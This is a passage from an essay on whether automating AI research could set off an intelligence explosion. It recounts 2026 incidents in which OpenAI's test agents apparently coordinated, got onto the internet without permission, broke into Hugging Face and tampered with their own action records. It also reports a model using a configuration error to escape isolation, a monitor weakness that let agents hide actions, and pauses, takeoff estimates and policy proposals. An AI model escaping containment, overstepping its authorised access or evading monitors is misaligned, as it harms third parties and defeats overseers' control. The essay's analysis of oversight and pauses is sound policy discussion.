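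The split between companies and universities is hard to interpret. People inside the companies had seen the newest systems and had watched earlier objections fail, but their money and careers also depended on success, and believers tend to seek out such jobs. Academics told the interviewers that their culture rewards criticism and that talk of an intelligence explosion could make a person look like a crank. The numbers are also weak evidence. Only 25 of the 182 people the researchers invited agreed to take part, and several of them had already published on self-improvement, so people with strong views were probably overrepresented.

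In 2025, one interviewee proposed a test, which was whether AI had made researchers ten times as productive. A year later, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that AI had made them about twelve times as productive, but the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The staff may therefore have passed a milestone that had sounded decisive, apparently without settling the question.

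### From the July attack to the October restart

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main events over the following months were these:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI identifies its own agents as the likely attackers |
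| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training; its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI lifts the hold on the largest run |
| about 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models after another incident |
| 28 September | news reports say OpenAI has shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | training resumes |
| 23 October | OpenAI announces the restart |

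*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) describes roughly 1,200 agents that were each meant to work alone on cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated with one another, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face to obtain private information and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. A Russian news article, Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, reports that one of the models involved was still in development. Outsiders learned about this unreleased model's behaviour partly because it had harmed another company.

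OpenAI needed seven to nine days to identify the attackers, and by then the victim had already gone public. That is not very fast for a company that could read its own agents' records. At the hundredfold pace in the earlier fast-takeoff example, AI's ability would have grown more than fivefold in nine days. In July it hardly changed, because a trained model doesn't become more capable just by running for a few more days.

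OpenAI then slowed down. It stopped one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on models it intended to release, and said in August that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported. It also isolated its research systems further from the internet and monitored more of what its models did. Профиль reports that OpenAI estimates this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. That is a substantial amount, and a company in a close race would be tempted to cut it.

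In September, about three weeks after the largest run had begun, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access despite the new protections. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found several, including a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on. OpenAI fixed what they found and restarted training after 11 days. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

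It is hard to tell how much safer the systems became. OpenAI said its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. But METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said in October that a review earlier in the year had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

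These events count against the most pessimistic version of the no-time argument. People noticed that something was wrong, found the cause, and paused valuable training twice in about two months. They could do this because they still controlled the computers and AI development was slow compared with their response. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more, so a nine-day investigation and an 11-day pause both fit inside one round of development. If a round took a week, a new generation of models could be at work before anyone had worked out what the last one did.

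The pauses also came after the incidents that prompted them. That is acceptable when the damage is limited and the company can repair it, as seems to have been the case here. Waiting for an incident would be a poor plan with a system that could copy itself elsewhere or do irreversible harm the first time it escaped.

### Calls to slow down

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, having the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. The other two are harder because no company can carry them out alone.

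Chan and colleagues published their paper on 28 September. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They argue that AI may soon automate most AI research, which could compress years of progress into months or less, and that governments should prepare now. They also say that AI's contribution to research has not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though it is probably getting close.

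The paper estimates how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, each day. In one set of research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the authors treat as a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, and the authors allow for a tenfold error either way. This assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than the AI of 2026. The estimate is also a poor guide to how much the 20 million would discover, since they would share the same limited supply of chips for experiments.

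The authors calculate that the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so that a year's worth of advances would take five weeks. They use Jones's equation with averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months. Each later doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before, and nine doublings take 17 months.

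That value of λ is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated effort should make the gain less than double. Keeping the same returns ratio but lowering λ gives a slower rise:

| λ | β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 24% shorter | about 1.5 years |
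| 1.00 | 0.72 | 18% shorter | about 2 years |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 11% shorter | about 3 years |

Three years would still be very little time to write laws and build new institutions, so the correction doesn't undo the paper's case for preparing. The calculation also leaves out shortages of computing power and data, which could slow the rise much more or prevent it. The authors list both among their reasons for doubt. In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) likewise reported for Axios that the authors consider an explosion far from certain.

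The paper first calls for standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast progress is going and what limits it, along with outside auditors. Companies use their new systems internally before anyone outside sees them, and the paper finds that existing laws either don't properly cover this use or don't specify what companies must report. It also suggests that governments consider limiting how much AI's abilities may rise in a given period, and arrange in advance how to pause particular work in data centres.

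The researchers interviewed in 2025 would probably have agreed more on the reporting than on the limits. Almost all of them favoured some form of transparency, but they were divided over "red lines", fixed points that would trigger a strong response. One explained that defining such a point more precisely makes a rule worse at capturing the danger people care about. Anthropic's twofold threshold had a similar problem.

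Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed a slowdown. On 29 September Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Some arguments against slowing down are strong even for people who take an explosion seriously. Delay would postpone whatever medicines and other advances AI could bring, and Chan and colleagues themselves warn that a government could misuse its powers to hold back every company except a favoured one. These are good reasons to design limits carefully, but the worry remains that without preparation there would be no workable way to slow down if it became necessary.

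OpenAI's pauses show that a company will sometimes stop without a law requiring it, at least when its own systems have just caused an embarrassing incident. It is much less certain that a company would stop while AI was improving rapidly. OpenAI lost 11 days of progress when it paused for 11 days in September. If AI research were going ten times as fast, the same pause would lose nearly four months of progress at the old pace, and any rival that kept working would gain that much ground. The faster research went, the more a company would lose by pausing, just when a pause mattered most. This is a reason to agree on the terms of a joint pause beforehand.
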